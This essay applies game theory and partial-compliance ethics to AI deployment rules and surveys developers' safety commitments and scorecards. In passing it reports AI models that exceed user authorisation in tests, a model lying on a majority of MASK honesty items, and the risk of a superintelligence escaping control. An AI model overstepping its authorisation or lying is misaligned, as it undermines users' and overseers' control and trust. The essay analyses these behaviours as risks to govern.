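# Choosing AI deployment rules when other developers do not follow safety norms

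## The decision and the basic game

A deployment rule is a standing rule that sets the conditions under which a developer may release or use an AI model, and the safeguards required. Some companies write such rules for themselves, governments write others into law, and groups of companies or states can agree on shared ones. Whoever writes the rule knows that some developers will not follow it. A rule that would be best if everyone followed it can be useless or even harmful when only some do. But relaxing the rule to match the least careful developer can lead careful developers to take fewer precautions.

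Suppose a company has a new model ready to release. In tests the model sometimes goes beyond what the user authorised, and the company's rule forbids release until its engineers have dealt with the fault. A rival is about to release a similar model with weaker safeguards. If the company waits, it loses customers and the public gets the riskier product anyway. If it releases, the public gets two under-protected models instead of one, and the company's rule will be taken less seriously next time.

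Part of this happened in September 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that it did so because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. Its competitor Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day of the announcement, but with precautions. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, noted that Anthropic had added protections against hacking that it previously kept for stronger models. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and put off early training of its next one by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI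 models to improve safety* quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on "costly delays". CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported him saying that the delay could grow longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

A company in this position can wait, release to a restricted set of users, add safeguards, or match the rival. It can also decide beforehand whether its rule should depend on what rivals do. A regulator can bind every firm in its jurisdiction, but it must decide how strict to be when some firms will evade the law or operate abroad. A group of companies or states can set a common rule for its members, but it also needs a policy for members who cheat and for outsiders.

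The developers all care about the total risk of catastrophe, but none of them controls it alone. Suppose each of two developers independently adds a 2 percent yearly chance of catastrophe if it is careless and a 0.5 percent chance if it is careful. If both are careless, the total is about 4 percent. If one becomes careful, the total falls to about 2.5 percent, most of which comes from the other developer's model. The total falls to about 1 percent only if both are careful.

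A negative externality is a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that companies will probably spend too little on preventing such harms, because a company that saves money on safety does not bear all the resulting losses. Customers, courts and regulators shift some of those losses back to the company, but customers can rarely judge how safe a complex model is, and no company could pay for the damage from a large enough disaster.

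### Three kinds of defector

In game theory, a defector is a party that does not cooperate. The term does not imply blame, and for AI developers it covers three different situations.

Some developers break their promises. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a press report that OpenAI did not honour its commitment to give 20 percent of its secured computing power to a team working on the control of very capable AI. As with broken promises generally, it helps to have terms clear enough that people can recognise a breach, someone who checks, and consequences for the developer's reputation, contracts or cooperation from others. Some patience is also warranted because, as Askell and colleagues point out, a company may fall short without intending to, and rivals may misread what it did.

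A developer that never agreed to follow safety standards has not broken a promise, and publicity about falling short of other companies' standards may not trouble it much. Somebody has to give it a reason to adopt those standards, or a legislature has to require it to. The reason need not be moral. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), which summarizes the Askell paper, gives the example of USB connectors. Manufacturers gain little by departing from the USB standard because their connectors would not fit most devices.

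A regulator cannot fine developers outside its jurisdiction, and tightening the domestic rule may add to their number, since AI companies can relocate fairly easily, as Askell and colleagues warn. But it can make access to its market conditional on following the rule. Electronics manufacturers had to give up lead solder to sell in the European Union, so a maker that kept using it was little threat to those that complied. This works less well against a developer that can do without the market, or whose model anyone can download. The government then needs an agreement with another government, or defences against a model it could not stop.

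### Two versions of the game

Whether a developer has reason to defect depends on what it would gain and lose. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a small model in which a few numbers determine the answer. The model covers two countries racing to build AI that can replace human thought in most tasks, but the arithmetic applies equally to two companies.

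Each of two companies chooses to be careful or to cut corners. Arriving first is worth *A* and arriving second is worth *B*. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to arrive first. If only one cuts corners, the careful company arrives first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either cuts corners, both bear the expected harm *c* from a riskier system.

A payoff is the value of an outcome to one party, and higher is better. Let *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25. If both companies are careful, each gets a payoff of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If only one cuts corners, it gets 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − *c* = 8 − *c*, and its careful rival gets 4 − *c*. If both cut corners, each gets 6 − *c*.

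With a shared cost of 1, the payoffs are as follows, the company's own first in each cell:

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Company cuts corners** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If the rival is careful, a company gets 7 by cutting corners and 6 by being careful. If the rival cuts corners, the company gets 5 by doing the same and 3 by being careful. Cutting corners is therefore the dominant choice for both companies, meaning that it is better whatever the other does. They end up with 5 each, although both would prefer the 6 they would get if both were careful. This outcome is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither company can gain by changing only its own choice. The top two rows show the externality, since a company that abandons care while its rival keeps to it gains 1 and lowers the rival's payoff by 3. This game is the prisoner's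 dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran at the RAND Corporation in 1950.

Raise the shared cost to 3 and leave everything else alone:

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Company cuts corners** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the other developer takes care, a developer now does better by taking care too (6 against 5). If the other cuts corners, cutting corners is still better (3 against 1). Neither choice is dominant, and there are two equilibria, a good one where both take care and a bad one where both cut corners. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. In the general formula, the game changes to this type at *c* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 2 with these numbers.

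A lone careful company still does very badly in the second table. This follows from the model's assumption that one corner-cutter is enough to impose the whole of *c* on both companies, so being careful alone adds no safety. In the illustration with yearly risks, it added a fair amount. Being careful alone can still be worthwhile if a second careless developer would add enough danger of its own, and Abraham and colleagues list this among the changes that would alter their game.

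### What a promise can change

Suppose the rival promises to be careful. In the prisoner's dilemma a company that believes the promise should still cut corners, and believing it only raises what it expects to get from doing so. Askell and colleagues give a general condition for this. Let *p* be the probability a company puts on its rival being careful. The company should be careful if the expected payoff of care is higher than that of cutting corners. For the second table this means

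6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*),

which holds when *p* is above two thirds. For the first table the same calculation asks for a *p* above 2, and no probability is that high. A believable promise can carry a company over the line in the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma there is no line to cross.

The game theorist Robert Aumann objected that a promise to be careful would carry no information in games like the second table. A company that means to cut corners still prefers a careful rival, because it then gets 5 rather than 3, so it would promise care whatever it intended. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested this on 162 people in Barcelona, nearly all students. In each pair, one player could tell the other in a non-binding note which move they intended to make. In the assurance game, 94 percent of receivers' replies to a cooperative note were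 cooperative, compared with 35 percent of moves in sessions without notes. In a prisoner's dilemma, senders announced cooperation 80 percent of the time, and 90 percent of the choices that followed were defections.

Aumann's objection had more support in another version of the experiment, where everyone knew that the sender had to choose a move before writing the note. Cooperative play after a cooperative note dropped to 52 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from the rate without notes. Students playing for about ten dollars are in a very different position from companies with billions at stake. Still, it seems reasonable to trust a safety pledge more if a developer makes it before deciding to launch than if it makes it afterwards.

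In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting corners is each developer's best choice unless someone changes the payoffs. In the first table, a penalty of more than 1 for cutting corners would produce an assurance game, and a penalty of more than 2 would make care the dominant choice. The need for such penalties is a large part of the case for law. Developers beyond the law's reach are a separate problem because the penalties don't apply to them.

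So it matters which table describes AI, and writers disagree. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is a "trust dilemma" because the race itself is so dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and lower the payoffs of racing until racing alone is worth exactly as much as joint restraint. They conclude that racing no longer dominates. That is only just true on their numbers, because racing still does as well as restraint against a restrained opponent and better against a racing one. This would count as a weak prisoner's dilemma under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's classification. They add that the risks may be worse than their table implies, which would make racing alone worse than joint restraint and turn the game into a trust dilemma.

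In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when the chance that a newly built superintelligence escapes control is high enough. The threshold is 50 percent if that catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The post argues that several heads of AI companies have given risk estimates high enough to put them in the assurance game.

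Each developer's choice, however, depends on what it believes the costs are, and beliefs in the industry differ widely. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called warnings of extinction "doomsday narratives", CBS News reported. If one developer puts the shared cost at 1 and another puts it at 3, the sceptic cuts corners whatever the other does. The worried developer, if it knows this, compares 1 with 3 and cuts corners too. One sceptic is therefore enough to undo the good equilibrium, even though the other developer would have kept to it. This seems to me the most awkward feature of partial compliance, in which some developers follow a norm and others do not.

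### Where the question comes from

Formal study of this problem goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford technical report published as a journal article in 2016. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

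When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that gives up a little safety gains a slightly better chance of winning, worth *se*/*µ* per unit of safety. It also adds risk in the cases it would have won anyway, a loss of 1/*n* per unit. The two balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. With *µ* and enmity *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. If enmity is halved, two teams choose full safety. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses less safety the narrower its lead.

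Every team in this model follows the same reasoning and none has promised anything, so the model explains the pressure on safety but is of little use for a mixture of careful and careless developers. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models such mixtures and finds that in a short race, private and collective interests conflict only over a middle range of risk. If a careless developer works one and a half times as fast as a careful one, that range is a 33 to 78 percent chance of a setback. Later work studies races that unfold over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when firms slow down without a government, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies such a race experimentally.

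Askell and colleagues asked what would lead developers to expect care from one another. They identified five factors. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the cells of the table: a larger gain from mutual care, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller prize for one that defects alone, and a worse result when everybody defects. The factors affect each other. If a protection raised the lone careful company's payoff in the second table from 1 to 2, the trust it needs would fall from two thirds to one half, and a rival that knew this would have more reason to expect care.

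Their analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, but they say this may be wrong, because later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If the gap between first and second place in the tables were 4 instead of 8, the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game at a shared cost of 1, not 2.

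## Choosing the level of compliance at which to judge a rule

In an assurance game, taking care is worthwhile only if enough others are likely to take care too. Many rules are similarly worth following only if enough others are likely to follow them. Anyone comparing two such rules has to assume how many people follow each one, and that assumption can determine which rule seems better.

Suppose rule A is worth 160*q* − 60 and rule B is worth 40*q* + 40, where *q* is the share of people who comply, anywhere from one half to everyone. At full compliance, A is worth 100 and B is worth 80, but at 60 percent compliance, A is worth 36 and B is worth 64. The two are equal when 160*q* − 60 = 40*q* + 40, which gives a *q* of five sixths, or about 83 percent. A is the more ambitious rule, and its value depends more on compliance. Each additional percentage point of compliance adds 1.6 to A's value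 and only 0.4 to B's.

### Full compliance and the second best

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished strict compliance theory from partial compliance theory. The first studies which principles would govern a society where everyone acts justly. The second studies how to deal with injustice, and covers topics such as punishment, just war and civil disobedience. Rawls granted that problems of partial compliance are more pressing, but he began with strict compliance because he thought it gave the only basis for understanding them systematically. In *Why Strict Compliance?*, May (2021) draws on Rawls's idea of society as a fair scheme of cooperation to try to settle whether principles of justice need to assume strict compliance at all.

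The best rule under full compliance is not always a good target under partial compliance, and getting closer to it can make things worse. "The General Theory of Second Best", a 1956 paper by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, showed this for economic optima, which require several conditions to be met. If one condition cannot be met, the best attainable result usually requires departing from the others as well, and meeting more of them may make matters worse. A common example is a monopolist whose factory pollutes. Breaking up the monopoly removes one fault, but output rises and so does pollution. If nobody can tax or limit the pollution, people may end up worse off.

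Rule A is the first-best rule in the example, but at 70 percent compliance it is worth 52 and rule B is worth 68. Urging everyone who will listen to follow A is therefore not the second-best policy.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska's *Partial Compliance Theory* distinguishes two questions that noncompliance raises. The first is what people who mean to comply should do when others will not, as with a state under attack in just war theory. The second is how to design requirements for people who will often fall short, as governments had to do with lockdown rules during the pandemic. Rule consequentialists have worked mainly on the second question.

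### Four ways to test a rule

Rule consequentialism judges acts by rules, and rules by the consequences of people accepting them. Brad Hooker set out its best-known modern version in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), and Driver (2002), a review with the same title, gives his formula in full. In short, an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it, and the best code is the one with the highest expected value if the "overwhelming majority" of each new generation internalised it. Hooker sets that majority at 90 percent.

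People can internalise a rule without always complying with it. Holly Smith, in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules* (2010), explains that people who have internalised a rule are disposed to follow it, feel guilty when they break it and resent others who do. They may still give in to temptation or misapply the rule. If 90 percent of people have internalised a rule, compliance could therefore be rather lower than 90 percent.

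Testing rules at 100 percent compliance would rule out rules about punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) explains that such rules would take effort to teach and do no good in a world where everyone keeps every rule. Testing at a level far below 100 percent would lose the idea that moral rules are for everybody. Hooker treats 90 percent as a compromise, but Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, admit that these considerations do not require exactly that figure.

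Michael Ridge objected in 2006 that the figure is arbitrary, and that a code chosen for 90 percent may suit other societies badly. In his example, the code would forbid moral preaching because it is overbearing where nearly everyone accepts good rules, but preaching may be a duty where only 60 percent do. Hooker and Fletcher reply that the code needs no clause about preaching, because it already contains duties to do good for others and to prevent disasters, both up to a limit of self-sacrifice. Those duties require preaching when it is the most useful thing a person can do within that limit. This is a good answer for rules broad enough to require different conduct in different conditions, but it does not help with a rule like A, whose value drops whenever people stop following it.

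Ridge proposes calculating a code's value at every level of acceptance from 0 to 100 percent and taking the average. Hooker and Fletcher found that one extreme value can distort this average. Suppose one code is worth 100 whether 1, 50 or 100 percent of people accept it, while another is worth −10 at 1 and 50 percent and 323 at 100 percent. The averages are 100 and 101, so the second code scores higher even in a society that has no hope of universal acceptance. They also object to the amount of work involved, since comparing three codes at every whole percentage takes 303 calculations.

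Smith suggested comparing each code at the level of acceptance where it does best. The generation that teaches a code can partly choose how many people accept it, for instance by teaching more harshly, but beyond some point the burden of persuading each additional person outweighs the benefit. On this view, a rule-maker should pick the code with the best result at its ideal level of acceptance and aim for that level. This test suits a rule-maker with a good deal of control over compliance. A rule-maker without that control may miss the level at which the chosen code does well. Tobia, in *Rule Consequentialism and the Problem of Partial Acceptance* (2013), imagines a code that does best only when between 55 and 65 percent of people accept it and does worse than a steadier code at nearly every other level.

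Tobia would weight each level by how likely it is. If *p*(*n*) is the probability that *n* percent of people accept a code and *u*(*n*) is its expected value when they do, the code's score is the sum of *p*(*n*) × *u*(*n*) over all levels. The probabilities belong to the particular code, and this matters a great deal, because a demanding code may attract fewer followers. Suppose that 75 percent would comply with rule A and 90 percent with the easier rule B. The tests then divide as follows, with Ridge's average taken over the range from 50 to 100 percent, where the two formulas apply:

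| Test | Compliance assumed | Rule A | Rule B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 100 percent | 100 | 80 | A |
| Hooker | 90 percent | 84 | 76 | A |
| Ridge | 50 to 100 percent, evenly weighted | 60 | 70 | B |
| Smith | each rule's best level | 100 | 80 | A |
| Tobia | 75 percent for A, 90 percent for B | 60 | 76 | B |

Tobia's test seems right for anyone choosing a rule at a particular time. It uses information that an even average ignores. On these forecasts, A would need compliance above 85 percent to beat B, and a rule-maker can investigate whether that is likely. The test will sometimes favor a code with a small chance of a superb result, but Tobia finds that gamble acceptable if the odds are good enough. The test also requires a lot of calculation, which he would divide among many people. Another problem is that forecasting compliance gives some power to people who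 plan to break the rule, since they may get a softer one by making their intentions known.

### Which costs count

A code that people would be better off having may still be too burdensome to teach. In the encyclopedia's example, a demanding code is worth 5 more than a simple one once people accept it. But the burden of teaching is 7 for the demanding code and 1 for the simple one, so the simple code comes out ahead by 1.

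Hooker counts the costs of getting each new generation to internalise a code. They include time, effort and psychological strain, and they come round again with every generation, since, as Hooker and Fletcher put it, infants are born about as selfish as their predecessors. He also counts the cost of maintaining and reinforcing the code afterwards, Smith notes. He leaves out the cost of getting people to give up rules they already hold. That omission covers much of what a company or legislature would call a transition cost, the one-off cost of moving from one rule to another. (The encyclopedia, confusingly, uses the term for the teaching costs that Hooker does count.)

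The encyclopedia gives two reasons for the omission. If people have grown up believing that women should be subservient to men, their attachment to that belief should not count against a code that treats the sexes equally. And if such attachments did count, the right code for Mississippi in the 1960s might differ from the right code for Michigan because racist rules were more entrenched there. Hooker's theory does break ties in favor of established rules, on the ground that large changes tend to have unexpected and mostly bad effects.

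These are good reasons to leave transition costs out when ranking rules, but the costs still matter when deciding whether to switch. If the values in the last row of the table are yearly, moving from A to B gains 16 a year, and a transition cost of 40 would take two and a half years to recover. A rule-maker who expects compliance to change within that time might do better to keep A.

### What everyone else does

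Smith ends by rejecting all of these tests, including her own, for two reasons. The first concerns rules whose demands depend on what others do. Three factories stand on a river, which stays healthy if no more than one of them discharges waste into it. Burning the waste costs more than discharging it. A sensible-looking code tells each owner to discharge if both or neither of the others are discharging, and to burn if exactly one is.

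Suppose all three owners obey the code. They may all be discharging, and the river is filthy, or two may be burning while the third discharges, and the river is clean. Every owner is following the code in both cases, so full compliance has no definite value. Smith thinks that a theory by Donald Regan, which makes cooperation itself part of the requirement, may avoid this problem.

Her other reason is that 60 percent acceptance leaves 40 percent of people doing something else, and the code's value depends on what they do. She compares two codes in a case with two people, one of whom accepts the code. The first code calls for an act worth 100. The second calls for an act worth 90, which is also what a selfish person would do. Conventional morality calls for an act worth 10. Someone who visibly breaks a code suffers disapproval worth −25, and guilt adds −5.

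If the person who rejects the code is selfish, the first code yields 100 + 90 − 30 = 160. The second yields 90 + 90 − 5 = 175, because nobody can see that the selfish person is not following it. If that person follows conventional morality instead, the ranking reverses even though the acceptance rate is the same. The first code then yields 100 + 10 − 30 = 80 and the second yields 90 + 10 − 30 = 70.

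The encyclopedia reports that some rule consequentialists answer by comparing the results of teaching a code to everybody, whatever mixture of belief and disbelief follows. They don't have to stipulate an acceptance rate, but they still have to predict the mixture. Tobia's test also requires a prediction, because the expected value at each level includes a guess about the people who do not comply. Relying on such predictions may be as damaging as Smith says for a moral theory meant to hold everywhere and always, but a rule-maker dealing with a few known parties can at least investigate what they would do.

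### What one owes when others default

Peter Singer imagined ten children drowning in a pond and ten adults on the shore, each able to rescue all the children alone. If every adult helps, each has to save one child. Nine of the adults walk away, which raises the question of what the tenth must do.

Most people would say that the tenth adult must save as many children as possible. Kugelberg and Stemplowska describe a view that treats the nine defections like any other circumstance. If a fallen tree had kept the nine away, the tenth would have the same duty. The principle stays the same but requires more work, perhaps too much to demand.

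Liam Murphy disagrees in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), where he treats the duty to help as belonging to the whole group, with each member owing a fair share. According to a review of the book, his "compliance condition" is that the demands on someone who complies should not exceed what they would be if everyone complied. So a person's share stays the same when others defect, and the tenth adult who has saved one child has done enough.

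The case for Murphy's view is fairness to the person who stays. The philosopher David Miller's chapter *Taking up the slack?* (Miller, 2013) adds that the nine are moral agents, so the responsibility for their failure should remain with them. A blog post, *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008), replies that the people in need should not suffer for others' moral failings either, and that they would suffer much more than the person who stays. Kugelberg and Stemplowska also ask when Murphy's shares become fixed. If five adults leave, why not divide the ten children among the remaining five? And if adults arrive at the pond a few seconds apart, no moment stands out as the time to set the shares.

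Murphy still has defenders. *The limits of nonideal duties* argues that three common objections to his view fail, and that the rival view tends not to specify where the duty to do other people's work stops.

Taking up the slack can be both required and unfair. In *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, Finley (2023) attributes the unfairness to the people who leave the work undone, who wrong both those they fail to rescue and those who have to do more because of them. His real-world example is Italy, which ran naval rescues in the Mediterranean after a ship sank off Lampedusa in 2013, then asked the rest of the European Union to share the cost. Italy had both a duty to keep rescuing people and a fair complaint against its neighbours.

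This seems the most convincing account of the pond, but it has a practical weakness. The philosopher L. J. Cohen worried that people will be more willing to defect if they know that someone more conscientious will do their share for them. Finley replies that the defector still acts wrongly, but he leaves open whether defection would become more common, which a rule-maker would need to know.

A duty can also disappear when others don't follow it. If nearly every factory on a river pollutes it, an owner who pays for clean disposal loses money without making the river cleaner. On Smith's reading, Hooker would not require the owner to pay. But Hooker and Fletcher's code excuses people from restraint only towards those who refuse to show them the same restraint, and it does not limit what anyone owes to third parties in need.

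Some duties do not depend on how many other people comply with them. Hooker and Fletcher give the example of the duty not to kill innocent people, which holds however many others are killing them. Murphy agrees that duties not to harm are not shared out in the way that duties to help are. It therefore matters a great deal whether an act counts as harming someone or as failing to help.

### "If we do not, someone else will"

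Jonathan Glover opened a 1975 paper, available in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), with the case of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out that if he refuses, someone equally able will accept. Glover noted that a similar argument was used to defend Britain's arms sales to South Africa. The argument would excuse too much. It would even excuse a hired killer, since someone else is always willing to do the job.

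Glover first separates it from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's plate of 100 beans. A week later, troubled by conscience, each instead takes one bean from every villager's plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, yet all of them go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, or one lunch. The Pomona College course notes *Making No Difference* (2019) call this his principle of divisibility.

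The principle does not settle the scientist's case, because his refusal would not remove even a hundredth of the harm if a replacement did identical work. Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not help much either. It would be terrible if all scientists worked on chemical weapons, but a full description of the act includes the fact that someone else would take the job. David Lyons argued that, once such facts are included, the question has the same answer as asking about one person's act. Ignoring what others would do can be dangerous, because a state that considered only what would happen if all states disarmed might disarm alone and be destroyed.

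Glover thinks it more promising to check whether the replacement would leave everything else the same. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere that the other applicants might not look for. Openly refusing on principle could have some effect on colleagues, and he could campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Small acts can also start or slow what Glover calls spirals. For example, when people sell a currency, confidence falls and more people sell. The claim that someone else will take the job can spiral in the same way, because it is true partly because other candidates believe it and act on it.

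Side effects sometimes favor accepting the job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may have little influence to lose, and Glover admits that he might be right to accept if only consequences count. But even when there is a 90 percent chance that someone equally harmful would take the job instead, a person who refuses it prevents a tenth of the harm on average.

Many people would say that the scientist should refuse anyway, to avoid being the one who does it. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's resolve that lies might rule the world but not through him. He tests it on a case from Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots the other one. Williams thought it far from obvious that the visitor should agree. To Glover, refusing looks like keeping one's hands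 clean while other people suffer for it.

Glover's criticism is much stronger against the visitor than against the scientist, because the visitor's participation would save nineteen lives, while the scientist's would only leave things no worse. MacAskill (2014), writing about career choice, argues that every moral theory should give some weight to making a difference, which is hard to deny. But it does not follow that an act is permissible because it makes no difference. If someone else would certainly do exactly the same thing, that removes one reason for refusing, but anyone who believes in a separate duty not to take part in harm still has another.

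### Applying this to AI developers

A deployment rule should be judged at the level of compliance it is likely to get. Each version of the rule needs its own forecast, which should include what developers who ignore the rule would do, since some may keep decent safeguards of their own and others may keep none. Rules that depend on what rivals do need particular care. If two developers each promise to hold back only while the other does, they keep their promises whether both hold back or both release.

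A rival's carelessness does not excuse a developer from its duty not to release a model that will injure people. Extra work to protect the public from the rival's model is more like rescue, and a careful developer may have to do more than its share of it, up to some limit. A developer that defends a release by saying a rival would release a similar model anyway needs evidence that the rival's model would arrive as soon, reach as many people and be at least as dangerous. Even with that evidence, it is in the scientist's position. To be in the visitor's position, it would have to show that its own release leaves the public safer, which depends partly on how many users would otherwise move to the rival.

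## Finding out who complies

To forecast how well developers will comply with a rule, a decision-maker first has to identify the developers whose conduct would change the risk. Lists of signatories are a poor guide to who they are. For example, Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, has signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek has not. Which developers matter also depends on the danger. For a rule against helping people make biological weapons, a small developer whose model anyone can download may matter more than a large one that can monitor how customers use its service.

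The decision-maker then has to find out what each developer has promised or must do by law, what it has done, and how much of that an outsider could have seen. Most of the public record concerns three sets of promises.

### The record so far

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

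Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company would publish a safety framework naming the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Details were due before a summit in France in early 2025.

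Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The number was still twelve in September 2026, when Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks for *Silent Revision* (2026). METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows six signatories that have published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai. The other two are borderline. IBM has summarised its existing practices but has not published a framework for severe risks, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

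The EU code dates from July 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission's page on it, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), listed 21 companies that had signed in full and Elon Musk's xAI, which had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign. Declining is not itself a breach of the law. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer that stays out of the code has to show by other means that it meets the EU's AI Act.

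The broadest recent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded nine companies. The institute chose the companies based on their performance leaderboard rank, continued investment and region. The table shows the companies' grades alongside their promises.

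| Developer | Seoul commitments | Framework published | EU code | Index grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | signed | yes | in full | C+ |
| OpenAI | signed | yes | in full | C |
| Google DeepMind | signed | yes | in full | C |
| Meta | signed | yes | declined | D+ |
| Z.ai | signed | no | no public position | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | not signed | no | no public position | D− |
| xAI | signed | yes | one chapter | F |
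| DeepSeek | not signed | no | no public position | F |
| Mistral | signed | no | in full | F |

Whether a company signs is evidently a poor guide to the rest of its conduct. Mistral signed both sets of promises and came last, while Meta refused one set and came fourth.

### Publishing a policy, following it and having a good one

xAI's framework of August 2025 shows why these need separate answers. xAI published it, about six months late. It included a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later, as Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, recounts, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. The company's explanation was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Even if xAI had kept to the limit, a rule that permits a model to lie in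 almost half of the test cases is a weak one.

METR's count of frameworks shows only how many companies published one. Its comparison of their contents shows that some companies left out things they had promised at Seoul to include. Only nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a deployment and eight set conditions for halting development, while Cohere's did neither.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed how good the twelve policies are on paper, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall is in things that some competitor already promises.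 The study checked whether each framework describes a process, but did not test whether the process works or whether the company follows it, so a company could earn credit for a danger threshold set far too high.

Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring whether companies keep their promises, because they looked for evidence of action. Vague promises made this hard, and their two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the 480 scores. The scoring was also sometimes too lenient. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got the full score for marking AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

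The Index combines practice, disclosure and quality into one grade, and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. This makes it useful as an overall opinion but poor evidence that a company broke a particular promise. Its results differ from those of Stelling and colleagues because the two measure different things. Meta scored higher than Google DeepMind on written commitments, by 21 percent to 20, but trails it on the Index.

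The Index also records how far companies have put their Seoul frameworks into effect. Anthropic reported that most of the measures in its framework were operating, while the institute lists OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's as in progress. The institute could not check what companies reported and assumed official statements were true. None of these studies, then, establishes that a given safeguard was working when a given model was released.

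### Four ways to misread the evidence

A company that publishes no evidence of following a safety norm may still be following it. Eleven of the sixteen companies in Wang and colleagues' study, including Apple, Nvidia and Meta, scored zero on protecting model weights. A zero meant only that the search found no adequate public evidence. Apple and Nvidia very likely do something to guard valuable software, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences where thieves could read about them. Mistral has broken its promise to publish a framework, but it may have written one that only officials have read, because signatories of the EU code must give a framework to the EU's AI Office if their models are powerful enough to pose systemic risk.

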